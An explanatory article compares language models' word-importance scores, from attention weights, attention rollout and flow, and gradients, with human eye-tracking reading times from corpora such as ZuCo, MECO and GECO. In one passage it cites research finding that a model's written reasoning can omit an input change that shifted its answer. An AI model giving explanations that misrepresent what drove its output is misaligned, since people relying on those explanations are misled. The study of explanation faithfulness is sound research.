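# Checking language models' word importance against human eye fixations

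## What eye fixations record and what a model's importance scores are

An eye tracker, usually built around a camera, records many times a second where a person is looking. When the person is reading, the record shows how long their eyes rested on each word. Psychologists have long used these records to study how people understand sentences. Researchers now also use them to study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some words in a model's input affect its computation more than others, and several methods express the size of each word's effect as a number, called an importance score. Researchers can compare these scores with reading times to check whether the words that affect the model more are also the ones readers spend more time on.

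### How the eyes move through a text

When people read, their eyes alternate between stops, called fixations, and jumps, called saccades. Readers take in new text only during fixations because the visual system suppresses input during saccades. Rayner (2009), in *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search*, put the average fixation in silent reading of English at 225 to 250 milliseconds. Individual fixations range from 50 milliseconds to 600 or more. The average saccade covers seven to nine letters and takes about 30 milliseconds.

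Readers also skip many words, passing over them without a fixation. They fixate content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives) about 85% of the time and function words such as "the" or "of" about 35% of the time, largely because function words are short. By Rayner's figures, 10 to 15% of a skilled reader's saccades are regressions, which move back to earlier text. Most regressions land on the previous word, but they go further back when the reader doesn't understand the text.

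More recent data give somewhat different rates. Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025), in *OneStop*, recorded 360 people reading newspaper articles. In ordinary reading, they skipped 55% of the words on the first pass and never fixated 36%, so they fixated nearly a fifth of the words only when they went back. Regressions made up 23% of their saccades. These rates vary with the material. In CELER, a corpus of isolated sentences, readers skipped 26% of the words.

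The eye tracker records only time-stamped screen coordinates. Software groups neighbouring samples into fixations, for instance by requiring that they fall within a small window on the screen, and then assigns each fixation to the word whose area contains it. Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, warn that the settings at every step affect the results. For example, a minimum fixation length of 50 milliseconds gives different word times from a minimum of 150.

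### From fixations to a number per word

Suppose someone reads the sentence "The nurse filed the overdue report." The eyes land first on "nurse" for 180 milliseconds, then on "filed" for 240. They skip "the" and make two fixations in a row on "overdue", of 230 and 170 milliseconds. Then they jump back to "filed" for 210 and finish on "report" with 220. From this record researchers compute six standard measures:

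- First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on a word.
- Single fixation duration is the same quantity, but it exists only for words that received exactly one fixation on the first pass.
- Gaze duration adds up all fixations on a word from the moment the eyes first land there until they first leave.
- Go-past time runs from the first landing on a word until the eyes move beyond it to the right, and includes any time spent on earlier words in between.
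- Total reading time adds up every fixation on the word, rereading included.
- Fixation count is the number of those fixations.

| Word | First fixation (ms) | Single fixation (ms) | Gaze duration (ms) | Go-past time (ms) | Total reading time (ms) | Fixation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| nurse | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 1 |
| filed | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 450 | 2 |
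| the | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| overdue | 230 | – | 400 | 610 | 400 | 2 |
| report | 220 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 1 |

Which word ranks highest depends on the measure. "Overdue" has the longest gaze duration, but "filed" has the longest total reading time. The go-past time for "overdue" is 610 milliseconds, including 210 that the reader spent looking at "filed", on the assumption that trouble with "overdue" sent the eyes back. Researchers usually classify the measures as early or late. *Cuentos*, a corpus of Spanish narrative reading, links early measures to automatic processes such as word recognition and late ones to more deliberate processing.

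Conventions for skipped words differ too. *EMTeC*, a corpus of eye movements on machine-generated texts, gives a word a first fixation duration of 0 if the reader skipped it on the first pass. Berzak and colleagues exclude words with no fixations from their average durations.

### Why looking time stands in for attention

Eye fixations can indicate what a reader is attending to because vision is sharp only in the central two degrees of the visual field, so a reader has to point the eyes at whatever needs close inspection. Rayner reviews two kinds of experiment that show how much reading depends on this small region. In moving-window experiments, a computer leaves the text normal around the point of fixation and replaces the letters everywhere else, updating the display as the eyes move. When only the fixated word and the next one were intact, and the other letters were replaced with similar-looking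 ones, people read about 10% more slowly and did not notice anything wrong. Moving-mask experiments instead cover the letters at the centre of vision, which makes reading very difficult, if not impossible.

People can attend to something without looking at it. In simple laboratory tasks, they hold their eyes on one point and respond to things elsewhere. Rayner argued that readers rarely attend to one place while looking at another, except that their attention moves to the next target shortly before their eyes do. Just and Carpenter's (1980) eye-mind hypothesis makes a stronger claim, that the eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is working on it. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, list this among the field's more contentious assumptions and stress that researchers infer attention from gaze and cannot measure it directly.

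There is good evidence that the eye-mind hypothesis holds only roughly. In the boundary experiment, a computer shows a wrong word or a string of letters in place of a target word, then swaps in the target during the saccade towards it. Readers spend 30 to 50 milliseconds less on the target if they had a correct preview, so they must have begun processing it while still looking at the previous word. Processing can also continue into the next fixation. Readers appear to process skipped words mostly during the fixation before the skip, so the zeros for "the" in the table do not mean that the reader ignored it. Some saccades also fall short, leaving the eyes on the end of one word while attention is already on the next.

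Readers sometimes think about something else while their eyes keep moving across the page. *Eye movements during mindless reading* (Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, 2010) studied this mindless reading. An eye tracker records fixations during these periods too.

People also look longer at words that are hard to process, which is the biggest difficulty in comparing fixations with importance scores. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion." Most readers assume that the hiker found a dog until "was" rules that out. Experiments consistently find that readers spend longer on such a word than they do when an earlier "that" has prevented the misreading. Yet "was" contributes almost nothing to what the sentence is about.

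Timkey and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult constructions, and tested whether the extra reading time followed from surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given its context. They estimated surprisal with 409 language-model estimators. Surprisal largely accounted for the slowdown when the eyes moved on to the next word. It did not account for regressions and rereading, which the team attributes to readers repairing a wrong analysis of the sentence. Total reading time combines these two kinds of time.

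Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, define a word's importance to include its relevance for understanding the sentence as well as its difficulty, novelty and surprisal. They approximate all of this by how much effort the word takes to read compared with the rest of the sentence. A high score for "was" is correct under that definition, although a person asked to underline the important words would probably not mark it. Much of the literature on gaze and language models uses "importance" in Hollenstein and Beinborn's sense, which is easy to confuse with the sense of what a person would underline.

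### Tokens, layers and attention in a language model

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Before a transformer processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, "overdue" might become "over" and "due". The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The version of BERT that researchers most often compare with human readers has 12 layers, and a mid-sized recent model such as Llama 3.1-8B has 32.

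Each layer updates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens' vectors. This step is called attention, and an attention weight is the share that one token's new vector draws from another token. In the nurse sentence, the updated vector for "report" might draw 40% from "filed", 25% from "overdue" and the rest from the other tokens. A layer makes several such mixtures in parallel, each with its own weights, and researchers often average these weights.

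Using the word "attention" for both human readers and transformers causes confusion. In a transformer, attention is a weighted average, and Mouratidi and Poesio (2025) note in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks* that the mechanism is not explicitly modelled on human attention in reading. Measurement is needed to tell whether the two resemble each other.

In an encoder transformer such as BERT, every token can use information from the whole sentence, and training consists largely of filling in blanked-out words. In a decoder transformer such as GPT or Llama, a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, and training consists of predicting the next token. A decoder's vector for "nurse" therefore contains no information about the report, which comes later in the sentence, while an encoder's vector may.

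Readers sometimes look back at earlier words, and Hollenstein and Beinborn cite these regressions in response to some researchers who regard encoders as less realistic than decoders because people read from left to right. A reader who goes back to "filed" after seeing "overdue" is looking at an earlier word with knowledge of a later one, and total reading time includes that second look. Hollenstein and Beinborn also expect a decoder to give the opening words of a sentence disproportionate importance, because later tokens cannot contribute to the prediction of earlier ones.

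### Computing a score and asking for one

One way to obtain importance scores from a model is to compute them from quantities inside it. Attention weights are the most obvious choice. Attention flow combines the weights of all the layers, and gradient saliency measures how much the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. All three methods require access to the model's internals and produce a score for each token. Researchers then combine the token scores into a score for each word.

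Researchers can also give the model a sentence, ask which words matter most, and treat the reply as the score. This works even when the developer keeps the model's internals closed. But the reply is generated text like any other answer, so the words it lists are not guaranteed to be the ones that shaped the model's output on the original task. A similar problem is known in step-by-step reasoning, the explanation that a model writes out on the way to an answer. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which a biasing change to the input shifted such reasoning, although the explanation never mentioned the change.

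Numbers from inside the model also need interpretation. Mouratidi and Poesio describe the dispute over attention weights, in which critics showed that very different sets of weights can lead to the same prediction.

### What the comparison is for

Cognitive scientists make the comparison to judge how well a language model serves as a model of human reading. A program may handle language as well as people do but process it in an entirely different way, and eye movements offer evidence about that process. Mouratidi and Poesio describe their aim in these terms, as does *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026), which compares ordinary language models with vision-language models, which are trained on images as well as text. Participants read articles sentence by sentence while an eye tracker and a brain scanner recorded them, and the researchers tested how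 well the models' attention predicted brain activity and regressions.

The other purpose is to judge an explanation method. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer may highlight the words with the highest importance scores, but different methods highlight different words. Reading times provide an outside standard for choosing among the methods. Hollenstein and Beinborn used them this way when they proposed saliency as a "cognitively more plausible" metric for interpreting language models.

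Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In eye-tracking research, "plausible" has the narrower meaning that the explanation picks out the words people find important.

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and the reverse. Suppose a model that rates film reviews has learned to call a review positive whenever it mentions a certain director. An explanation that puts all the weight on the director's name is faithful, but few people would accept it as a good reason. One that highlights "delightful" is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give a different example, a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions. Its training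 pushes it towards what people find convincing, but doesn't ensure that its explanations reflect how the model decided. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

Researchers test for faithfulness by deleting or changing the words an explanation identifies and observing whether the model's output changes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) calls for such interventions instead of subjective judgement, and lists attention among the methods whose explanations are often plausible but not faithful. A comparison with reading times does not change the model's input. It bears directly on plausibility, but it bears on faithfulness only if there is some further reason to think that the model and the reader rely on the same words.

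## Choosing an eye-tracking corpus and scoring words by reading time

Researchers who compare a language model with human readers usually download an eye-tracking corpus instead of recording eye movements themselves. A corpus contains texts and the eye movements of people who read them. The choice of corpus determines who the readers were, what they read and for what purpose, all of which affect how closely a model appears to match them.

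### The Zurich corpus

Several of the best-known comparisons use ZuCo, the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus. *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading* (Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of 12 native English speakers reading 1,107 sentences, a total of 21,629 words. Each person read them over two sessions of two to three hours each. An infrared video system, the EyeLink 1000 Plus, measured eye position 500 times a second while scalp electrodes recorded brain activity. The published total of 154,173 fixations covers all the readers but includes only first-pass fixations. It excludes fixations from rereading, which count towards total reading time.

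The sentences belong to three tasks. In the first, people read 400 sentences from film reviews and rated the film from 1 to 5 after 47 of them. In the second, they read 300 biographical sentences from Wikipedia for general understanding and answered a multiple-choice question after 68 of them. In the third, they read 407 similar Wikipedia sentences while looking for a particular relation, such as a person's employer or an award the person had won. After each sentence, they answered whether it contained the relation, and 72 sentences did not.

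People spent an average of 7.2 seconds on each Wikipedia sentence in natural reading and 4.2 seconds when they had a relation to find, although the sentences were about equally long. They also skipped significantly more words when searching. The film reviews are harder to classify. Hollenstein and colleagues call them normal reading, and fewer than one sentence in eight required a rating. But Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, treat the same recordings as task-specific reading, in which people judge sentiment.

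Twelve readers is a small group, and some sentences have fewer. According to *Fast and Slow Rhythms of Naturalistic Reading*, two readers are missing one of the six blocks of the natural Wikipedia task. Wu and colleagues had to exclude one reader from the relation task because of a preprocessing problem. ZuCo's readers also saw each sentence alone on the screen, and *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification* cautions that this influences how people read.

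*ZuCo 2.0* (Hollenstein, Troendle and colleagues, 2019) added 18 readers and 739 Wikipedia sentences, 349 for natural reading and 390 for the relation search. In ZuCo 1.0 these two tasks took place on different days, so a difference between them, especially in brain activity, could be due to the day. In ZuCo 2.0 each person did both in one session, alternating between blocks of about 50 sentences. The two tasks share 63 sentences, which allows a direct comparison of the same sentence read for two purposes. ZuCo 2.0 also shares 185 sentences with ZuCo 1.0, so scores for those sentences can draw on up to 30 readers. It has no film reviews, however, so sentiment studies using ZuCo still depend on the original twelve readers.

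### Larger corpora and what they suit

Jakobi and colleagues keep an online catalogue of eye-tracking corpora that lists more than 55 features of each, which makes it fairly easy to look for one that fits a research question. A free software package downloads the public corpora.

GECO, the Ghent Eye-Tracking Corpus, is the obvious choice for studying reading in long contexts. In *Presenting GECO*, Cop, Dirix and colleagues (2016) had people read a complete novel, Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*. Fourteen English monolinguals read all 54,364 words in English, and 19 Dutch–English bilinguals read half the book in each language. *A Word on Words in Words* describes how the text appeared in paragraphs, with at most 145 words on the screen. Researchers can therefore test whether giving a model the preceding pages makes its word importance match the readers' fixations more closely,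 which ZuCo's isolated sentences don't allow.

MECO, the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus, is the corpus to use for testing whether a result from English holds in other languages. *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)* (Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 21 written languages and about 1,200 native speakers. Everyone read 12 encyclopaedic texts in their own language. Five are close translations of the English versions, and the research teams wrote the other seven on the same topics in each language. A finding that appears only in those seven might reflect differences between the texts more than differences between the languages.

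Other corpora have far more readers per text. OneStop, the newspaper corpus of Berzak and colleagues, has an original and a simplified version of every article. With second-language readers added, an average of 212 people read each paragraph, half of them in the simplified version, according to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025). Simplification reduced reading time by 12 milliseconds per word for native readers and 32 milliseconds for second-language readers.

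A corpus with many participants may still have few readers per sentence or cover few words. CELER has 365 participants, but half of its sentences had only one reader each, so their reading times can't be averaged across readers. Provo's 84 participants all read the same 55 short passages, so its scores are well supported but cover only 2,689 words.

*EMTeC* lets a researcher check whether people spend longer on the words that a model drew on most heavily while generating a text, which human-written texts cannot show. Its 107 participants read texts that three language models had generated, and the corpus includes the models' attention scores from generation. Hahn and Keller's corpus of news articles is small but well designed for studying how a reader's purpose affects reading, because some readers saw a question before the article and others only afterwards.

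| Corpus | Readers | Text | Language | Task | Useful for studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZuCo 1.0 | 12 | 1,107 single sentences | English | Film reviews with some ratings; natural reading; relation search | Sentiment and relation tasks that a model can also perform |
| ZuCo 2.0 | 18 | 739 single sentences | English | Natural reading; relation search | Natural against task-specific reading |
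| GECO | 33 | One novel | English, Dutch | Natural reading | Long context; bilingual readers |
| MECO | About 1,200 | 12 encyclopaedic texts | 21 written languages | Natural reading | Differences between languages |
| OneStop | 360 | 30 news articles in two versions | English | Reading with comprehension questions | Precise word scores; text difficulty |
| Provo | 84 | 55 short passages | English | Natural reading | Precise scores for a small set of words |
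| *EMTeC* | 107 | 42 machine-generated texts | English | Reading with a question and ratings | The attention of the model that wrote the text |
| Hahn and Keller | About 20 | 20 news articles | English | Question before or after the text | The effect of a reader's purpose |

All of these come from dedicated eye trackers; webcam recordings are cheaper but less precise in time and position. Even with good recordings, one model may do better than another on GECO but worse on MECO. *Through the Looking Glass* warns against attributing such a reversal to how well the models represent meaning, since the corpora also differ in genre, readers, task and preprocessing.

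### From milliseconds to shares

The most common score for a word is its relative fixation duration. Wu and colleagues compute it in three steps. They take each reader's total reading time on each word, divide it by that reader's total for the sentence, and average the resulting shares over the readers. For a word *j* and a group of *R* readers, the score is

score(*j*) = (1/*R*) × the sum over readers of [time on *j* ÷ time on the whole sentence]

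Suppose two people read "She won the medal in 1892".

| | She | won | the | medal | in | 1892 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A (ms) | 150 | 250 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Reader B (ms) | 200 | 300 | 100 | 600 | 0 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Reader A (share) | .15 | .25 | 0 | .40 | 0 | .20 | 1 |
| Reader B (share) | .10 | .15 | .05 | .30 | 0 | .40 | 1 |
| Averaged share | .125 | .20 | .025 | .35 | 0 | .30 | 1 |

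Reader B took twice as long as reader A. The usual order, dividing before averaging, weights the two readers equally and ranks "medal" above "1892". Averaging the milliseconds first and then dividing would give reader B twice the weight, and the two words would tie at .333.

The shares in a sentence add up to 1, so they depend on its length. The average word has a share of .10 in a ten-word sentence and .025 in a forty-word one. ZuCo's sentences run from 3 words to 62, so a share of .05 can be far below a sentence's average or far above it. Wu and colleagues therefore compare the model with the readers within each sentence, then average over sentences. A word's share can also change when the time spent on it stays the same. If reader B had spent 400 milliseconds on "1892" instead of 800, the share for "medal" would have risen from .30 to .375.

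### What to do with skipped words

In the example, reader A skipped "the", so the average includes a zero for that reader, as the formula requires. Not every corpus counts skipped words as zeros. For MECO, Siegelman and colleagues calculate durations only for words that a reader fixated at least once, and report skipping separately.

If we left the zeros out of the example, "the" would score .05, twice its present value, based on reader B alone. "In" would have no score, and the scores would no longer add up to 1. Keeping the zeros seems better for measuring how much of the readers' time a word received. But the score then combines how many people looked at the word with how long they looked, and these may have different causes. *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading*, an analysis of GECO, Provo and an older newspaper corpus called Dundee,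 reports this difference in its title. A model whose scores match the readers' on skipped words may therefore reflect something other than the processing of those words.

Some words score zero because the software removed their fixations. Both versions of ZuCo discard fixations shorter than 100 milliseconds, on the grounds that they are unlikely to reflect reading, so a word that someone looked at once for 90 milliseconds gets the same score as a word they skipped.

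### What averaging hides

Reader A spent the most time on "medal", then "won", then "1892". Reader B spent the most on "1892", then "medal", then "won". Their averaged scores rank "medal" first, "1892" second and "won" third, which matches neither reader's ranking.

Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters when comparing human readers with a model. They fine-tuned (further trained) the base version of BERT on labelled film-review sentences that are not in ZuCo, then computed gradient saliency for each word of the ZuCo reviews. They compared the model's scores with the human ones using the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The model's correlation with the averaged reader was .61. Its correlations with the twelve individual readers ranged from .28 to .51 and averaged .41.

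Wu and colleagues conclude that averaging across readers gives a more robust signal and that models correlate more with average human processing than with individuals' habits. Averaging does cancel some of each reader's quirks and recording errors, but this also raises the correlation with anything that has a little in common with every reader. Even word length would probably correlate better with the average than with most individuals. The rise from .41 to .61 is therefore poor evidence that BERT resembles a typical reader in some special way.

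Two studies can report very different levels of agreement because one averaged across readers before computing correlations. Comparisons between models within a study are safer. Wu and colleagues tested seven fine-tuned models on the film reviews, and the models rank in the same order whether one uses the averaged reader or the mean of the individual correlations.

They had also expected the models to agree more with people who did the task well, but found no such pattern. The person with the lowest agreement, .28, rated 89% of the films correctly, while the person with the lowest accuracy, 54%, had an agreement of .36. Calculated from the published figures for the twelve readers, the correlation between accuracy and agreement with BERT is close to zero, at about −.13. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate link, however, since a correlation would have to reach about .58 in either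 direction to be significant by the usual test. Accuracy on the film reviews is also based on only 47 ratings per person, and in the relation task most people scored above 90%, so their accuracy varied little.

### How reliable the reading times are

A word's score would come out somewhat differently with another group of readers. To estimate by how much, Siegelman and colleagues split the readers at each MECO site into two halves, averaged each half's times for every word, and correlated the two sets of averages. For total reading time among 50 readers of English in Britain, the halves correlated at .71. That figure describes groups of 25. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability *r′* of a group *k* times as large from the correlation *r*:

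*r′* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *k* = 2, the reliability of total reading time for the full group of 50 readers is .83. Reliability is lower for the same readers' gaze durations (.77) and first fixation durations (.59), which is one argument for using total reading time. It is highest, at .93, for whether readers fixated a word at all.

For total reading time, the corrected figures range from .92 for 57 Hindi readers to .59 for 38 readers of traditional Chinese. Group size explains some of this variation, since the small Norwegian and Turkish groups also had low figures, but it can't explain all of it, because 39 Basque readers reached .89.

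The population also matters. *Presenting the Signers’ Eye-movements in English Reading (SEER) Corpus* reports .69 for the total reading times of hearing people and .54 for those of deaf people who learned to sign early in life.

By the same formula, twelve people as consistent with one another as MECO's British readers would have a reliability of about .54. This is probably too low for ZuCo scores, because the MECO durations leave out skipped words, and a score that counts skipping as 0 is more reliable because readers agree strongly about what to skip. Still, it gives an idea of how much noise a dozen readers may leave in a word's score. Such noise lowers the correlation with any model, so weak agreement on a small corpus may be due to noisy reading data rather than the model.

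### Which readers agree with the model

More readers would reduce the noise, but real differences between people would remain. Brandl and Hollenstein (2022), in *Every word counts*, studied these differences with the first wave of MECO, which covers 13 languages. For each sentence, they correlated each person's relative fixation durations with first-layer attention weights from three multilingual models, including a multilingual version of BERT. They averaged the correlations rather than the readers' data, so their figures can be compared with the .41 in Wu and colleagues' study but not the .61, though the two studies also scored importance by different methods.

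Agreement with multilingual BERT ranged from .27 for English to .57 for Greek. Overall values differed for the other two models, but agreement was lowest in English and highest in Greek for all three. Testing only English would therefore have made these models look worse than testing any of the other languages.

Much of the variation seems to follow how thoroughly people read. Among people reading their native language, those who skipped more words agreed less with multilingual BERT (a correlation of −.41), and those who spent more time per word agreed slightly more (.19). When participants read English as a second language, the correlations were −.34 and .32. The correlation with skipping was strongest among readers of Hebrew, at −.70.

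Readers with larger vocabularies tended to agree less with the model. Brandl and Hollenstein measured vocabulary with LexTALE, a short test in which people decide whether strings of letters are real words. Among people reading the English texts, higher scores correlated with lower agreement (−.42). Dutch speakers reading Dutch showed the same tendency (−.36). Native English speakers also agreed with the model less on the English texts (.26) than any group of learners did (.30 to .34).

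Brandl and Hollenstein explain this through skipping. Skilled readers skip more words, while the attention weights in BERT's first layer are spread over many words, so a person who looks at nearly every word comes closer to the model. Word length also matters, because Finnish and Turkish build long words, which people skip less often. Some of the effect may be arithmetic, since all the words a person skips are tied at 0 and can't match the order the model gives them. On this evidence, high agreement with these attention weights suggests that a model reads more like a careful learner than an expert.

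Agreement also varied by word type. In most languages it was highest for adjectives and much lower for verbs, even though verbs took up an important part of the readers' fixations. Korean was the exception, with higher agreement on nouns, pronouns and verbs than in any other language. Brandl and Hollenstein found no meaningful effect of age or gender, but their participants were all university students, most under 30.

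Only some of these differences between people would reappear in a second recording. *Replicate Me if You Can* compared the same readers on separate occasions. Their overall level on each measure was stable, as was how much longer words slowed them down, but their individual sensitivity to a word's frequency or surprisal was not. Brandl and Hollenstein's results on skipping and reading time therefore concern fairly lasting traits. It would be much harder to show from a single session that certain people resemble a language model because they respond more strongly to surprising words.

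## Extracting word importance from a model's attention and gradients

To compare a model with human reading times, researchers run the model on the same sentence and compute a score for each word from the model's attention weights or gradients. A model produces far more numbers than there are words. For example, the base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights in each, so a 20-token sentence gives 144 tables of 400 weights. There are several ways to reduce these numbers to one score per word, and they often rank the words differently.

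### Raw attention

The simplest score comes from a single layer. Each set of weights, called a head, is a table in which row *i* lists the shares that token *i*'s new vector draws from every token. Researchers usually average the tables of all the heads. Each row adds up to 1, but the columns have different totals, and a token's score is the average of its column, the attention it receives:

score(*j*) = (1/*n*) × the sum over all tokens *i* of *w*(*i*, *j*)

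Here *n* is the number of tokens and *w*(*i*, *j*) is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*. Suppose token A gives .7 to itself and .3 to token B, while B gives .2 to A and .8 to itself. Then A scores (.7 + .2) ÷ 2 = .45 and B scores (.3 + .8) ÷ 2 = .55.

The choice of layer greatly affects the results. Sood and colleagues took the highest weights in the last layer and found clear differences between models and readers. Bensemann and colleagues averaged the weights in the first layer and found strong correlations between the two. Wu and colleagues attribute the conflict to these choices.

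Attention weights in the upper layers may be misleading because each token's vector there contains information from many other tokens. A large weight on the vector for "report" need not mean a large weight on the word itself. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested this on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the raw attention weights was .69 in the first layer, −.11 in the third and .29 in the last. In the examples they plotted, the weights above the third layer were almost uniform.

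### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back through all the layers to the input words. Both treat the model as a network of paths from a token in the top layer down to the input.

Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products, which is the same as multiplying the layers' attention matrices. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a connection and computes the maximum flow from a token in the top layer to an input token. A single path can carry no more than its smallest weight.

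Take the two tokens again, with a second layer on top in which A draws .6 from A and .4 from B. To find the importance of each input for the top A, we follow the two paths that lead to it:

| | Path through A | Path through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow to input A | smaller of .6 and .7 = .6 | smaller of .4 and .2 = .2 | .8 |
| Flow to input B | smaller of .6 and .3 = .3 | smaller of .4 and .8 = .4 | .7 |
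| Rollout to input A | .6 × .7 = .42 | .4 × .2 = .08 | .5 |
| Rollout to input B | .6 × .3 = .18 | .4 × .8 = .32 | .5 |

Flow ranks A above B, while rollout ties them. The flows add up to 1.5 because each is calculated separately using the network's full capacity, so researchers have to rescale them before treating them as shares. With more layers, paths begin to share connections. Adding up each path's smallest capacity then no longer works, and researchers need a maximum-flow algorithm to calculate the flow.

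The example leaves out residual connections. A transformer layer adds its attention mixture to the token's old vector instead of replacing it, so a token keeps more of its own information than the weights suggest. Abnar and Zuidema allow for this by averaging each attention table with one in which every token draws only on itself:

adjusted weight = 0.5 × attention weight + 0.5 if the two tokens are the same

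With residual connections included, the top A in the example draws .8 from A and .2 from B. In the layer below, A draws .85 from itself and .15 from B, while B draws .1 from A and .9 from itself. Rollout then gives .70 to input A and .30 to input B, and flow gives .90 and .35, so leaving out the residual connections caused the tie.

On the verb task, rollout and flow tracked the effects of replacing words much better than raw attention did in the upper layers. In the last layer, rollout reached a correlation of .71 and flow .70, a level flow had already reached by the third layer. But these figures are hardly better than the .69 for raw attention in the first layer. On a larger pre-trained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema found that the scores correlated only weakly with gradients, at .14 for flow, .13 for rollout and .09 for raw attention in the last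 layer.

Flow also takes a lot of computation. By their estimate, doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. Doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 2 for rollout and by 4 for flow.

Researchers must choose a top token to start from. Abnar and Zuidema use the special token whose final vector feeds the classifier, while Mouratidi and Poesio use the last token, where reading presumably stops. The starting layer seems to matter less. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) found that flow from early, middle and final layers agreed about equally well with readers. They attribute this to the narrowest pipe on each path, which limits the flow.

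Some researchers have linked attention flow to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's payoff fairly among its members. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) found that an earlier argument for this link overlooked that tokens can compete for capacity on the same connections. They proved that flows computed separately for each token are Shapley values, but only by defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows. They call this correspondence trivial, so it adds little to the case for using attention flow.

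Neither attention rollout nor attention flow depends on which output is being explained. If a model rates a review as positive, both methods give the same scores for "why positive?" as for "why not negative?"

### Gradients

A gradient does depend on the output. Researchers pick one output score *f*, such as the model's score for "positive" before it is turned into a probability. For each number in a token's vector, the gradient states how fast *f* would change if that number changed slightly. The gradient is therefore a list as long as the vector, and researchers reduce it to one number in one of three common ways:

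- The L1 norm adds up the absolute values in the gradient.
- The L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squares.
- Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the token's vector and adds up the products.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show that the choice can change the ranking:

| | Vector | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Gradient times input |
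|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token P | (4, −3) | (3, 4) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Token Q | (1, 2) | (6, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

P ranks first by the L1 norm and Q by the L2 norm. Gradient times input gives P a score of zero because the effects of its two numbers cancel out. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes the difference between the norms and gradient times input as one between sensitivity (how much changing the word would change the output) and saliency (how much the word contributed to the output). By these definitions the norms measure sensitivity, although eye-tracking researchers usually call them gradient saliency.

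Gradient times input can also be negative. In a review that the model rates as positive, "dull" may get a negative score because it counts against that rating, and rank below "the". Fixation times can't be negative, and readers may well look at "dull" for longer than at "the". The norms avoid this problem because they ignore direction.

All three scores depend on the gradient at a single point. When a model is very confident, the gradient may be close to zero even for the words that made it confident. The integrated gradients method instead averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) caution in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the choice of blank input can strongly affect the result, and that there is usually no correct answer to guide it.

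### Which output to take the gradient of

Someone reading a sentence for general understanding produces no single output, so it isn't obvious which *f* to use. The two best-known studies of gradients and reading times used different ones.

Hollenstein and Beinborn used the task on which BERT was trained. They hid one token of the sentence behind a mask, took the model's score for the correct token in that position, and computed the L2 norm of its gradient for every token in the input. They repeated this with each token masked in turn. For a masked token *i* and an input token *j*, the score is

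*s*(*i*, *j*) = L2 norm of the gradient, with respect to *j*'s vector, of the score for recovering *i*

They divided the scores by their maximum and summed *s*(*i*, *j*) over all *i* to get the importance of token *j*. A word therefore ranks high if the model's guesses about many other words are sensitive to it. In "The nurse filed the overdue report", "filed" might score high because it helps the model recover both "nurse" and "report".

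Wu and colleagues gave the model the whole sentence and a classification task, such as judging a film review as negative, neutral or positive. They computed a single gradient of the score for the correct class and took its L1 norm for each token. By this measure, a word ranks high if the classification is sensitive to it, whether or not it helps to predict other words.

| | Masked tokens | Correct class | Every token as target |
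|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Sentence with one token hidden | Full sentence | Instructions and full sentence |
| Output score | The hidden token | The correct class | Each token in turn |
| Norm | L2 | L1 | L1 |
| Gradients per sentence | One per token | One | One per token |
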